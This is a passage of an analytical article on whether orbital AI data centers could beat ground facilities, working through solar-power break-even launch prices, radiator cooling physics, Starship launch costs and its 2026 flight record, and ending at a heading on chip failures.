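Musk's argument therefore depends on cheap silicon cells, which Starlink satellites already use. Parrack and Moorhouse think data center satellites should use them too, because new chips would make the onboard computers obsolete after about five years anyway. An operator gains little from solar cells that last a decade longer than the computers.

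But if panels are cheap, needing fewer of them saves less money. In Parrack and Moorhouse's examples of solar plants on the ground, the panels for each kilowatt of continuous power cost about $3,000–5,100 installed. Even if orbit cut that by four-fifths and added no other costs, it would save $2,400–4,100. The panels to supply one kilowatt in orbit weigh 17.6 kg if they resemble Starlink's. Launching them would cost about $26,000 at the current price of $1,500 per kilogram that Parrack and Moorhouse give.

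Orbit can save more on the batteries that an off-grid solar plant on the ground needs than on panels. A commenter on Parrack and Moorhouse's online summary argued that the real tradeoff is between the cost of batteries and the cost of launch, and that the ground is the better choice if batteries cost less.

### When orbital solar power becomes cheaper

A May 2026 report by Parrack and Moorhouse, published by the research organization Forethought, calculates how cheap launch must become before solar power costs less in orbit than on the ground. It compares the cost of supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years with two designs in orbit and two for a ground data center with no grid connection.

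One orbital design uses panels like those of Starlink V3, which cost $1,198 and weigh 17.6 kg per continuous kilowatt. The other uses stripped-down silicon panels, which the report models from their components at $752 and 8.4 kg per continuous kilowatt. Both designs include the extra area needed to make up for wear.

On the ground, the cheaper design combines solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine that runs at 10% of its capacity. It costs $5,590 per continuous kilowatt. The other design burns no gas, so it needs 80 hours of batteries to keep the computers running more than 99.9% of the time. It costs $20,307 per continuous kilowatt, including $14,000 for the batteries.

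The launch cost at which orbit breaks even follows from these figures:

break-even launch cost = (cost on the ground − cost of the orbital panels) ÷ mass of the orbital panels

For Starlink-type panels against solar with gas, that is ($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg, or about $250 per kilogram. The same formula gives the other cases:

| Supply on the ground | Break-even, Starlink-type panels | Break-even, lighter panels |
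|---|---|---|
| Solar, batteries and gas | $250/kg | $574/kg |
| Solar and batteries at $175 per kWh | $1,088/kg | $2,320/kg |
| Solar and batteries at $50 per kWh | $519/kg | $1,133/kg |

Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that orbit's advantage is robust even if batteries fall to $50 per kilowatt-hour, which they consider well below any projection for 2025. That conclusion holds only when orbit is compared with a plant that burns no gas. Few developers in a hurry would build one, and Parrack and Moorhouse recommend a backup such as gas as the default. Batteries make up only 27% of the cost of the plant with gas, so moving to orbit can save much less.

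The calculation also favors orbit by charging the whole cost of the ground plant to its first five years. Solar panels on the ground commonly last more than 20 years, while those in orbit burn up with the satellite. If the ground equipment lasts 20 years and its batteries ten, five years of power from the plant with gas cost about $1,900 per kilowatt before interest. The break-even then falls from $250 to about $40 per kilogram for Starlink-type panels and from $574 to about $135 for the lighter ones. Interest would raise these thresholds, but not to their original level. In a related objection to Parrack and Moorhouse, a commenter on the EA Forum argued that writing off the chips over the same period in both places also favors orbit, because chips on the ground can keep working after a satellite reaches the end of its life.

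Many data centers are connected to the grid instead. Van Berkel puts the electricity bill for 1 GW at $0.6 billion a year, or $3,000 per kilowatt over five years. That is less than the $5,590 for the plant with gas if its entire cost is spread over only five years, but more than the roughly $1,900 if its equipment is used for its full life. Starlink-type panels would match the grid's price if launch cost about $100 per kilogram.

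At the $220 per kilogram that Musk named at Davos, those panels would cost about $5,100 per continuous kilowatt in orbit. That is slightly less than the plant with gas costs if its owner writes it off in five years, but 70% more than grid power. The lighter panels would cost about $2,600, less than grid power, if someone can build them at the price and weight that Parrack and Moorhouse assume.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reached a similar result by counting the launch of the whole satellite instead of the panels alone. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like Starlink v2 would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of its solar power, while US data centers pay $570–3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. The $810 leaves out the cost of building the satellite. It supports their conclusion that launch costs could become "roughly comparable" to an energy bill, but not the claim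 that orbital power would be five times cheaper.

Musk is right that solar panels yield more in orbit, because sunlight is stronger above the atmosphere and a dawn-dusk orbit keeps panels lit almost all year. Whether that makes power cheap depends on how long mass-produced silicon cells last there. If they lose only 15% of their output in five years, as Turyshev assumes, the break-even rises from $250 to about $340 per kilogram. If they lose 15% every year, the satellite needs so many spare panels that the break-even drops to about $150. Starlink has given SpaceX years of experience with silicon cells at 500 to 600 km, but that experience is a weaker guide to the higher orbits that avoid Earth's shadow.

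## How computers are cooled in a vacuum

Nearly all the electricity from a satellite's solar panels ends up as heat in its chips and wiring, and the satellite has to shed that heat as fast as it is produced. At Davos, Musk called a radiator that faces 3-kelvin space "a very efficient cooling system", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He is right about the temperature of space, but it has almost no effect on how large the radiator must be.

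### Why a vacuum insulates

On the ground, air or water flows past a hot chip and carries its heat away, but space has neither. A thermos flask keeps coffee hot in a similar way, because the gap between its walls contains almost no air. A satellite could carry water and let it boil off into space, but the water would soon run out. Over years of continuous work, a satellite can lose heat only as infrared light, which every warm surface gives off.

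The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

Emissivity is the heat a surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature. Good radiator paint reaches about 0.9. At 330 kelvin (57 °C), one face of a radiator with that paint sheds about 605 watts per square meter, so shedding 1 MW takes about 1,650 square meters, before allowing for heat from the Earth or safety margins.

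The same law gives the heat that comes back from the sky. A background at 3 kelvin returns about four millionths of a watt per square meter. At 100 kelvin it would return about 5 watts, still less than 1% of what the radiator emits, so a much warmer sky would cool the computers almost as well. The radiator's own temperature matters far more:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed by one face (watts per square meter) | Area for 1 MW (square meters) |
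|---|---|---|
| −40 °C (233 K) | 150 | 6,650 |
| 27 °C (300 K) | 413 | 2,420 |
| 57 °C (330 K) | 605 | 1,650 |
| 77 °C (350 K) | 766 | 1,310 |
| 127 °C (400 K) | 1,306 | 770 |

### Heat from the Earth

A satellite in low Earth orbit faces cold space on only some of its sides. At an altitude of 550 km, the Earth fills about 30% of the full sphere around the satellite. The radiator absorbs some of the infrared light the Earth emits and some of the sunlight it reflects.

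Turyshev allows for this in his estimate of 2,500 square meters of radiator for each megawatt of IT power. He assumes a radiator at 350 kelvin and an emissivity of 0.9:

| What the radiator must allow for | Total area (square meters) |
|---|---|
| 1 MW of heat from the computers | 1,310 |
| 25% more heat from the satellite's other equipment | 1,630 |
| 15% less emission because other parts block the view | 1,920 |
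| 150 watts per square meter absorbed from the surroundings | 2,500 |

A satellite with 100 kW of IT power would need 250 square meters of radiator, about the size of a tennis court and less than half the area of its solar panels. Turyshev's formula includes only one emitting face, but a flat radiator has two, so the satellite would need only about half that area if both faces had a clear view of the sky.

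Parrack and Moorhouse count the heat emitted from both faces of the panel. In the thermal appendix to their Forethought report, a white panel at 20 °C emits 770 watts per square meter and absorbs 137, for a net loss of 633. At 40 °C the net loss is 866. But their formula underestimates the heat absorbed from the Earth. They assume that the paint absorbs 9% of the Earth's infrared light, the same share as for sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so the correct share is 92%. They also count the Earth's light on only one of the two faces. With both errors corrected, the net loss at 20 °C is about 520 watts per square meter.

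The satellite could make up for this by turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun. Parrack and Moorhouse assume one face is in full sunlight, which accounts for 123 of the watts the radiator absorbs. Without that sunlight, the corrected figure rises to about 645 watts, slightly more than they first calculated, although the warm solar panels might then heat part of the radiator. If a panel emits from both faces, turning it edge-on is better than having it "pointed away from the sun", as Musk describes, because that leaves its back in sunlight unless something shades it.

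### From the chip to the radiator

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so without a heat pump the radiator has to be cooler than the chips, with the temperature dropping at every step between them. In a typical design, heat passes from the chip through its casing into a cold plate, a metal block with channels for coolant. A pump pushes the coolant through tubes to the radiator, a panel that unfolds after launch and spreads the heat over its surface.

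Parrack and Moorhouse report that modern chips automatically slow down at about 83–85 °C and that liquid coolant usually runs 15–25 °C below the chip. They conclude that the coolant can be at most about 40–60 °C. Turyshev assumes a hotter radiator, at 77 °C. With his other assumptions unchanged, a radiator at 60 °C would need about 3,250 square meters per megawatt, and one at 40 °C about 4,700. The consultancy BCG's figure is within this range, at roughly 400 square meters for a 100 kW satellite, or 4,000 per megawatt.

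Musk assumes hotter chips, writing on X two days before the Davos session that GPUs "are designed to operate" at 370 kelvin, or 97 °C. Van Berkel used that as the radiator temperature and calculated that a Starlink V2 mini satellite producing 40 kW would need 19 square meters of panel emitting from both faces. The satellite's radiators look two to three times smaller in pictures, so it may produce less power than he assumed. He concludes that a 100 kW satellite could plausibly conduct heat from its chips to its radiators without active cooling. But his calculation leaves out heat from the Earth and any temperature drop between chip and radiator, so it gives a minimum radiator size.

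Running the chips hotter would allow a much smaller radiator. At 400 kelvin, Turyshev's 2,500-square-meter radiator would shrink to about 1,300 square meters. But hot transistors leak more current, which wastes power, and they have less margin for error at high speed. Turyshev notes that fast processors generally have to stay well below the temperature that would destroy them to remain efficient and last.

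Faster pumping also allows a hotter radiator, because it reduces the temperature drop along the loop. A satellite that moves 125 kW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips needs about 3 kg of water per second. Halving the temperature rise requires doubling the flow, and pump power can grow faster than the flow. The extra power requires more solar panels and produces more heat. A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but Parrack and Moorhouse judged that it was not worth the trouble.

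These problems grow with the size of the spacecraft. The startup Starcloud proposes a station built from modules of about 40 MW. By Turyshev's figures, each module would need 100,000 square meters of radiator, about 14 soccer fields, with more than a ton of water flowing through it per second. A 100 kW satellite has to move its heat only a few meters. SpaceX and Google both plan fleets of separate satellites, which makes cooling easier but connecting the computers harder.

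*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) divides the computers into replaceable 5 kW modules. If a pump fails and coolant stops flowing through a module containing 10 kg of aluminum, the module warms by about half a degree per second, so the software has only about a minute to shut it down before it is 30 °C hotter.

### How much a radiator weighs

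The International Space Station shows how far existing hardware is from what a data center needs. Its main radiators can shed about 70 kW, which is not enough for one modern 120 kW rack. They are also heavy, at about 13 watts per kilogram according to Parrack and Moorhouse. The proposed designs shed far more heat for their weight:

| Radiator | Heat shed (watts per kilogram) | Mass for 1 kW of heat (kg) |
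|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 | 77 |
| Turyshev's example | 100 | 10 |
| Parrack and Moorhouse, at 20 °C | 175 | 5.7 |
| Parrack and Moorhouse, at 40 °C | 360 | 2.8 |
| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | 400 | 2.5 |

Part of the improvement comes from warmer coolant. Parrack and Moorhouse say the station's coolant leaves its radiators at about −40 °C, and a loop at 20–40 °C sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter. The rest has to come from lighter materials. They assume carbon-fiber panels 1 to 1.5 mm thick and add 50% to the weight for pipes and pumps. The tethered design uses thin aluminum tubes with graphite fins, and its 5 kg radiator cools a 2 kW computer.

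Nobody has flown radiators this light at the scale of a data center. The best evidence comes from ground tests of carbon-composite panels by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Parrack and Moorhouse infer from those tests that a complete system could shed about 90 watts of heat per kilogram. That is seven times the space station's figure, but half of their conservative assumption and slightly below Turyshev's.

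Radiators also have to survive small meteoroids and debris. Turyshev calculates the chance that nothing punctures a radiator as e^(−N), where N is the average number of punctures expected during the mission. N grows with the radiator's area and the mission's length. If N is 1, a radiator with a single coolant loop has a 37% chance of avoiding a puncture. Dividing it into 20 separate loops would limit the average loss to about 5% of its capacity, but the extra valves and pipes add weight. Parrack and Moorhouse report no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flights, which is encouraging, although Starlink's radiators are much smaller than a tennis court.

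Another design needs no pumps or separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar panels, which would also act as the radiator. Flat sealed chambers would spread the heat without moving parts, using a liquid that evaporates near the chip and condenses elsewhere. Thousands of these panels would form a 16 MW satellite.

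A satellite's solar panels have enough surface to radiate away all its heat, because the satellite cannot produce more heat than the sunlight it absorbs. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight on its front and emits from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9 settles at about 58 °C, or roughly 65 °C with the heat from the Earth. Running the chips hardly changes this average, since their electricity comes from the same sunlight. However, the chips themselves would be hotter than the panel, so they would be close to the temperature at which they slow down.

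### Whether cooling is a barrier

Many critics think the size of the radiators rules out large orbital data centers. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, a Universe Today article, cites Turyshev's figure of 2,500 square meters in describing the first of three physical obstacles, which he calls "prohibitive in a number of ways". BCG is less pessimistic. It says large radiators make satellites significantly heavier and more complex, but expects lighter designs to help.

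Turyshev's figures do not show that cooling makes orbital data centers impossible. He calls cooling a "first-order architecture driver", meaning that engineers have to design the whole satellite around it. His radiator accounts for 12.5 kg per kilowatt of IT power, between a fifth and somewhat over a third of the satellite's total mass. That is a large share, but he treats it as one design burden among several.

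Parrack and Moorhouse found cooling to be a smaller problem than they expected. In their conservative scenario, radiators make up 13% of the satellite's mass and 4.5% of the data center's total cost. In their median scenario, with warmer radiators, the shares fall to 8% and about 2%. Correcting their formula for the Earth's heat would add only about 1% to the total cost. If nobody improves on the space station's design, they estimate that the heavier radiators would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, or $1.7 billion at $50 per kilogram.

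SpaceX presents cooling as a benefit of orbit in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which it filed with the Federal Communications Commission in March to answer objections. The company argues that constant sunlight and the "radiatively-cooling vacuum of space" make orbital data centers the cheapest and cleanest way to build computing capacity. They would also save the water that many data centers on the ground use for cooling. The filing gives no size, weight or temperature for the radiators, so it does little to support the claim about cost. The water saving is real but small, since Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that even 100 times today's data center capacity would use a relatively small share of US water.

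SpaceX acknowledges that infrared telescopes can detect the satellites' waste heat. The company says it is working with the National Science Foundation on limits, because no widely accepted standard exists. It is also considering shading its radiators or turning them to reflect less sunlight toward the ground, though the best angle for astronomers may not be the best for cooling.

### What cooling costs on the ground

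Cooling in orbit can save at most what ground-based data centers spend on cooling, a modest part of their cost. Van Berkel estimates that cooling equipment for a 1 GW facility costs $5–10 billion, or 15–20% of its construction cost. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about $3 billion. Cooling also uses electricity, about 7–10% of the total at Google's and Meta's efficient sites. Van Berkel puts energy at $0.6 billion a year, so the electricity for cooling would cost $0.2–0.3 billion over five years.

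The cost of cooling in orbit depends mainly on the price of launch. At today's $1,500 per kilogram, launching Turyshev's radiators for 1 GW would cost about $19 billion, far more than cooling on the ground. At Musk's $220 per kilogram, launching them would cost about $2.8 billion, not counting the cost of building them. The radiators in Parrack and Moorhouse's two scenarios cost about $2.2 billion at $250 per kilogram and $0.7 billion at $100, including launch.

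Parrack and Moorhouse conclude that cooling could cost less in orbit than on the ground, but this is less certain if the ground cooling equipment lasts 20 years, as they assume for the rest of the facility. Their $3 billion for that equipment would then come to about $0.75 billion over a satellite's five-year life, or $1 billion with electricity. Cooling in orbit would be slightly cheaper than that in their median scenario and twice as expensive in their conservative one. With van Berkel's higher figures, cooling on the ground would cost $1.5–2.8 billion over five years, so even free radiators would save less than $3 billion on a facility that costs $35–60 billion to build.

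## What it costs to launch a kilowatt of computing

Solar panels and radiators in orbit save money only if launching them is cheap. Musk expects full reusability to cut the cost by a factor of 100, to less than about $220 per kilogram ($100 a pound). He did not give a starting price, so it is unclear whether the two figures agree.

### A hundred times cheaper than what

Musk made the claim while contrasting Starship with Falcon 9, so a listener would probably take Falcon 9 as the starting point. Turyshev cites SpaceX's published price of $74 million for up to 22,000 kg to low Earth orbit, or about $3,360 per kilogram if the customer uses the full capacity. A drop to $220 per kilogram would be a reduction by a factor of 15. A reduction by a factor of 100 would bring the price to $34 per kilogram, or $15 a pound.

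Musk was probably comparing Starship with the rockets that came before SpaceX. In the prospectus for its June 2026 stock sale, SpaceX cites NASA figures that put the historical average launch cost at $18,500 per kilogram, and it expects Starship to be as much as 99% cheaper, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. A 99% cut would bring the cost to $185 per kilogram, or $84 a pound, which fits both of Musk's numbers. By the same NASA figures, Falcon 9 had already cut the average by 85%, to $2,700 per kilogram.

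| Starting point | Dollars per kg | Reduction needed to reach $220 | One hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, whole program | $54,500 | 248 times | $545 |
| Historical average | $18,500 | 84 times | $185 |
| Falcon 9, list price | $3,360 | 15 times | $34 |
| Falcon Heavy, 92% below the average | $1,480 | 7 times | $15 |
| Falcon 9, internal cost | $629 | 3 times | $6 |

The Shuttle and internal-cost figures come from an investment newsletter, Delta-V's *The Cost-to-Orbit Collapse*, and the internal cost is only a reported number. Falcon Heavy's figure is close to the $1,500 that Parrack and Moorhouse use as today's launch cost.

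No rocket of this kind can reach a hundredth of Falcon 9's internal cost. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that each Starship launch burns about $900,000 of liquid oxygen and methane and needs perhaps $1.1 million of work on the ground. With a payload of 150 metric tons, those two expenses come to about $13 per kilogram, even if the rocket itself cost nothing.

### Cost and price

SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost, while everyone else pays the price it sets. If Delta-V's $629 is roughly right, SpaceX charges outside customers about five times what a Falcon 9 flight costs it. It can do this because no rival is close to Falcon's price, and Starship may have even less competition. Parrack and Moorhouse report that Blue Origin shelved its work on a reusable upper stage in 2025, and that China's Long March 9 is not due to fly before 2030.

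Even if Starship is cheap for SpaceX to fly, launches may not be cheap for Google or Starcloud. The blog Live in the Future puts the market price of a Starship launch at about $600 per kilogram, almost three times Musk's figure. At that price, orbit might become the cheapest place for SpaceX's computers but remain too expensive for everyone else's. SpaceX would also lose revenue by launching its own computers instead of paying cargo, but only while customers want more flights than it can offer.

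SpaceX's internal launch cost also depends on whether it counts development spending. The company has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, compared with about $400 million to develop Falcon 9, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Recovering that sum over 1,000 flights carrying 100 tons each would add $150 per kilogram. SpaceX can reasonably ignore past spending when it decides whether to launch one more satellite, but its shareholders will want the money back from some line of business.

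### Kilograms per kilowatt

The price per kilogram becomes a cost of computing only when combined with the weight of the satellite:

launch cost per kW = dollars per kg × kg per kW

Published estimates of satellite weight per kilowatt of computing differ by a factor of up to six. Musk's memo on the xAI purchase gives 100 kW of computing per ton of satellite, or 10 kg per kilowatt. From that figure, Van Berkel calculates that 1 GW would weigh 10,000 tons and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, a cost he calls modest next to the price of a data center on the ground. Turyshev estimates 34–59 kg per kilowatt of IT power and uses 40 as a representative value.

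Turyshev's total per kilowatt consists of 16.9 kg for solar panels, including spare area for wear, 12.5 kg for radiators, and 5–30 kg for the rest of the spacecraft. For a satellite with 100 kW of IT power, the largest items in that remainder are the mounting, cold plates and wiring around the computers (300–2,000 kg), the structure (200–700 kg), and the thrusters and their fuel (80–500 kg). He also calculates that a fleet of 20 computing satellites, with four others to handle traffic with the ground, would weigh about 49 kg per kilowatt, including shared equipment.

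Musk has not published a similar breakdown, and it is hard to see how one could add up to 10 kg. Even Parrack and Moorhouse's stripped-down panels and lightest radiator together weigh about 11 kg per kilowatt, without counting computers, structure or fuel. The best existing solar arrays in Turyshev's survey deliver 165 watts per kilogram. Arrays that good would reduce his 16.9 kg of panels to about 10 kg, so the panels alone would account for roughly the whole 10 kg.

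Real satellites are heavier too. Van Berkel lists a Starlink V3 at 2,000 kg and 100 kW of solar power. That is 20 kg per kilowatt, twice the weight he uses for the launch cost. If the same satellite produces only the 50 kW that Parrack and Moorhouse calculate, it weighs 40 kg per kilowatt. Adding Turyshev's 25% allowance for power that never reaches the computers raises these figures to 25 and 50 kg per kilowatt of IT power. A Starlink is an imperfect model because it carries large antennas that a data center could do without, but it lacks the big radiators that a data center needs.

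Ten kilograms might still be possible later, if the solar panels also serve as radiators. Servers can also be made lighter. Parrack and Moorhouse assume they weigh 17% less than ground hardware in their median scenario and 54% less in their optimistic one. But for satellites that SpaceX could launch by January 2029, the evidence supports 40 kg better than 10 kg.

The two estimates lead to very different launch bills for each kilowatt:

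| Launch cost | 10 kg/kW (Musk) | 25 kg/kW (Starlink V3, van Berkel's power) | 40 kg/kW (Turyshev) | 59 kg/kW (Turyshev, heaviest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400/kg, Falcon 9's list price | $34,000 | $85,000 | $136,000 | $200,600 |
| $1,500/kg, today's cost in Parrack and Moorhouse | $15,000 | $37,500 | $60,000 | $88,500 |
| $600/kg, possible Starship price | $6,000 | $15,000 | $24,000 | $35,400 |
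| $220/kg, Musk's figure | $2,200 | $5,500 | $8,800 | $13,000 |
| $100/kg | $1,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 | $5,900 |

At Falcon 9's list price and 40 kg per kilowatt, launching 1 GW would cost $136 billion, two to four times as much as van Berkel's complete data center on the ground, chips included, so orbit could not be the cheapest place for AI. At Musk's $220 per kilogram, the launch cost falls to $8.8 billion, or 15–25% of the ground facility's construction cost. That is no longer prohibitive, but it is more than four times the $2 billion that van Berkel considered modest, and an operator has to pay it again about every five years. The later comparison of full costs has to add the cost of building the satellite and compare the total with the cost of what the satellite replaces on the ground, which Turyshev puts at $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt.

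### Starship's record up to December 2026

Everything in the lower rows of that table depends on Starship. Its first stage, the Super Heavy booster, lifts the second stage, called the ship, then flies back to the launch site, where two mechanical arms on the tower catch it in midair. The ship continues to orbit, releases its cargo and must survive reentry before the arms can catch it too.

When Musk spoke at Davos, Starship had flown 11 times without entering orbit. SpaceX had caught three boosters and flown two of them again. The second reflown booster, used on Flight 11 in October 2025, kept 24 of its 33 engines from its earlier flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*. The upper stage had a worse record. Parrack and Moorhouse count three failures in a row in early 2025, followed by two flights that ended with controlled splashdowns.

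SpaceX then switched to a larger third version of Starship, which first flew on 22 May 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*). On 24 July, Flight 13 released 20 of the new Starlink satellites during an hour-long trip halfway around the world (Fortune, 2026). The ship came down so gently in the Indian Ocean that it stayed afloat. The booster relit only some of its engines for landing and hit the Gulf of Mexico hard (The Next Web, *Starship came home in one piece*).

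Starship first reached orbit in September, on a three-hour flight. It reached orbit again on 13 November with Flight 15, which released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. Boyle (2026) reported in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* that the tower's arms caught the ship on 14 November, after 14 orbits and 22.5 hours. It was SpaceX's first attempt to catch a ship, and nobody had caught one before.

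SpaceX planned to catch both stages on Flight 15 but lost the booster, which cannot fly again. Early reports differed on the reason, with one citing a fuel alarm and another a guidance problem. SpaceX's account, relayed by EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026), connects the two. The burn meant to return the booster to the tower ended early because of low fuel mass, and the guidance system then automatically called off the catch and steered the booster offshore. SpaceX was still looking for the root cause. The booster exploded a few feet above the water, according to Malik (2026) in *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch*, but an Associated Press report quoted by Slashdot's *SpaceX Falls Short of Historic Double Starship Catch* (2026) says it exploded after splashing down.

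No ship has flown twice. *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Flight 16 will use two new vehicles, so it will not reuse the ship that SpaceX caught in November. SpaceX has tested the new ship's six engines and aims to launch on 16 December at the earliest.

Musk hoped to prove full reusability in 2026. By early December, SpaceX had brought a ship back from orbit in one piece, which was the harder half of recovery. But it had not recovered both stages from the same flight or reflown a ship. All three boosters it had caught were first-version models, so it had not yet recovered or reused a booster of the kind that would launch data centers.

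### How many flights make a cheap one

Parrack and Moorhouse calculate what reuse is worth. Written as a formula, their method is:

cost per kg = (booster cost ÷ its flights + ship cost ÷ its flights + operations) ÷ payload

They assume that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, and their figures imply $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the ship. They also assume that operations and refurbishment cost $5 million per flight at first, falling to $2 million as SpaceX gains experience. Their assumed payload is 200 tons, or 150 when both stages have to save fuel for landing. According to Tunguz, the prospectus gives only 100 tons for the fully reusable version, so the last column below repeats the calculation with a third less payload in every row.

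| Flights per vehicle | Cost per flight | Cost per kg, Parrack and Moorhouse | Cost per kg, a third less payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster 1, ship 1 | $95 million | $475 | $713 |
| Booster 10, ship 1 | $41 million | $228 | $342 |
| Both 10 | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| Both 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| Both 50 | $4.8 million | $32 | $48 |
| Both 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

By these numbers, Musk's $220 per kilogram would be easy to reach. With 100 tons of payload and $5 million of operations per flight, each vehicle would need to fly only six times. Falcon 9 boosters typically reach about 15 reuses, and one has reached 34. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* reports a more ambitious goal of $10–100 per kilogram, which assumes 100 flights per vehicle.

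The table also shows why, in Parrack and Moorhouse's figures, flying a vehicle 100 times instead of once cuts the cost per kilogram by a factor of only 25. Reuse divides the construction cost per flight by 100, but each flight still needs fuel and ground crews, and a reusable rocket carries less payload.

Other analysts expect a much higher cost if SpaceX keeps losing ships. In the prospectus, SpaceX acknowledged for the first time that it could launch its new Starlink satellites without full reusability. The satellite analyst Tim Farrar responded that such a Starship might not be much cheaper than Falcon 9, at up to $100 million per launch, or $1,000 per kilogram, according to *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026). Parrack and Moorhouse's figure is $228 per kilogram because they assume a much cheaper flight and 80% more payload. At Farrar's figure, launching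 a kilowatt of computing that weighs 40 kg would cost $40,000, the top of Turyshev's range for the ground infrastructure it would replace.

### What has to happen after a catch

A caught ship is cheap to fly again only if it needs little repair. The ship enters the atmosphere at nearly 8 km per second, far faster than any booster, and its underside heats to more than 1,400 °C. Thousands of ceramic tiles protect the steel beneath. Parrack and Moorhouse report that Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship.

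SpaceX has been working on the heat shield flight by flight. On Flight 11 it deliberately removed tiles from some of the hottest spots, and it had lined most of the others with heat-resistant felt, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Starship Succeeds in Final Test Flight of 2025* (2025). The ship that floated in July gave engineers their first look at an undamaged heat shield after reentry. The ship caught in November came back from orbit without touching seawater, so engineers can now take it apart and count the hours it would take to make it ready again. SpaceX has not announced that number, which would be a better guide to launch costs than the catch itself.

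If both stages fly ten times with 100 tons of payload, construction costs $9 million per flight. SpaceX could then spend another $13 million per flight on repairs and operations and still reach $220 per kilogram. To reach $100, it could spend only $1 million, which would not cover fuel and ground work, so it would have to fly each vehicle more often or carry more. The Space Shuttle shows that reuse alone does not guarantee low costs, because its orbiters flew repeatedly and the program still cost $54,500 per kilogram.

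Payload is the second gap. By van Berkel's figure of two tons per satellite, the 26 Starlinks on Flight 15 weighed about 52 tons, half of what SpaceX promises for the reusable Starship. If a Starship costs what Parrack and Moorhouse assume and flies once, launching 52 tons costs about $1,800 per kilogram, more than they give for launches today. The savings expected from a bigger rocket are therefore still in the future, though a test flight is not meant to be economical, and The Space Review reports that SpaceX plans to carry 60 of these satellites at a time.

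A data center also has to go to an orbit that is harder to reach. Flight 15 aimed for an altitude of about 275 km, and the satellites climbed from there with their own thrusters. A launch to a near-polar, dawn-dusk orbit can't use the speed of the Earth's eastward rotation, which is about 0.4 km per second in Texas. The ship's own weight is fixed, so the extra fuel reduces the cargo it can carry. Turyshev defines launch cost as the cost of reaching the orbit where the satellite will work, which for a data center will be higher than the usual figure for low Earth orbit.

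### Flight rate and the case for volume

Starship's Flight 16 would lift off 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest interval so far, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026). That pace would give 11 flights a year. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) reports that Musk is targeting 10,000 a year by 2030, more than one an hour. SpaceX wants each ship to fly up to three times a day, but its fastest turnaround of a Falcon booster is nine days.

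The flight rate affects cost because SpaceX pays for factories, launch pads and engineers whether or not anything flies. Suppose these cost $1 billion a year. At 11 flights a year, each flight's share is $91 million, or about $910 per kilogram with 100 tons of payload. At 200 flights, the share is $5 million, or $50 per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse's $5 million for operations is therefore plausible only for a rocket that flies every few days.

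Falcon 9 is the best evidence that SpaceX can lower launch prices far enough. Van Berkel attributes its tenfold price advantage over the earlier trend to first-stage reuse and economies of scale, and counts 12 to 16 launches a month in 2025. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) adds rocket size as a third source of savings, since SpaceX and Blue Origin both hope to lower the cost per kilogram by launching more mass at once.

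Launching Starship often enough to lower its cost requires a lot of cargo. Computing satellites can't provide it while they are still too expensive to build a business on, but Starlink can. SpaceX wants 100,000 V3 Starlink satellites, which would take about 1,700 flights at 60 per launch, and they earn money from internet customers regardless of what happens to orbital computing. SpaceX could therefore bring down the cost of Starship before launching its first large data center, an advantage no startup has.

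Frequent reuse limits the savings from mass production, however. The cost of making each unit usually falls with every doubling of output, but if each ship flies 100 times, 1,000 flights need only ten ships. Most of the later savings would have to come from faster and simpler work between flights.

The later savings from reusing Starship matter less for computing than Musk's emphasis on a factor of 100 suggests. For a satellite of 40 kg per kilowatt, Parrack and Moorhouse's figures give a launch cost of $19,000 per kilowatt if SpaceX throws each Starship away after one flight, about $3,700 if each flies ten times, and about $800 if each flies 100 times. Flying each Starship ten times instead of once saves about $15,000 per kilowatt, and the next 90 flights save only about $3,000 more.

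## Chip failures, replacement and data links

Cheap launches make a satellite's weight affordable, but the chips on board are expensive wherever they run. Van Berkel estimates that a 1 GW facility on the ground holds $12–20 billion of computing hardware, or $12,000–20,000 per kilowatt. At Musk's price, launching a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt would cost less than that, $8,800 per kilowatt. The cost of computing in orbit therefore depends heavily on how much work each chip does before it fails or becomes outdated, and on whether data reaches it fast enough to keep it busy. At Davos, Musk did not discuss the chips' cost, their lifespan or the data links they would need.

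### How often AI chips fail

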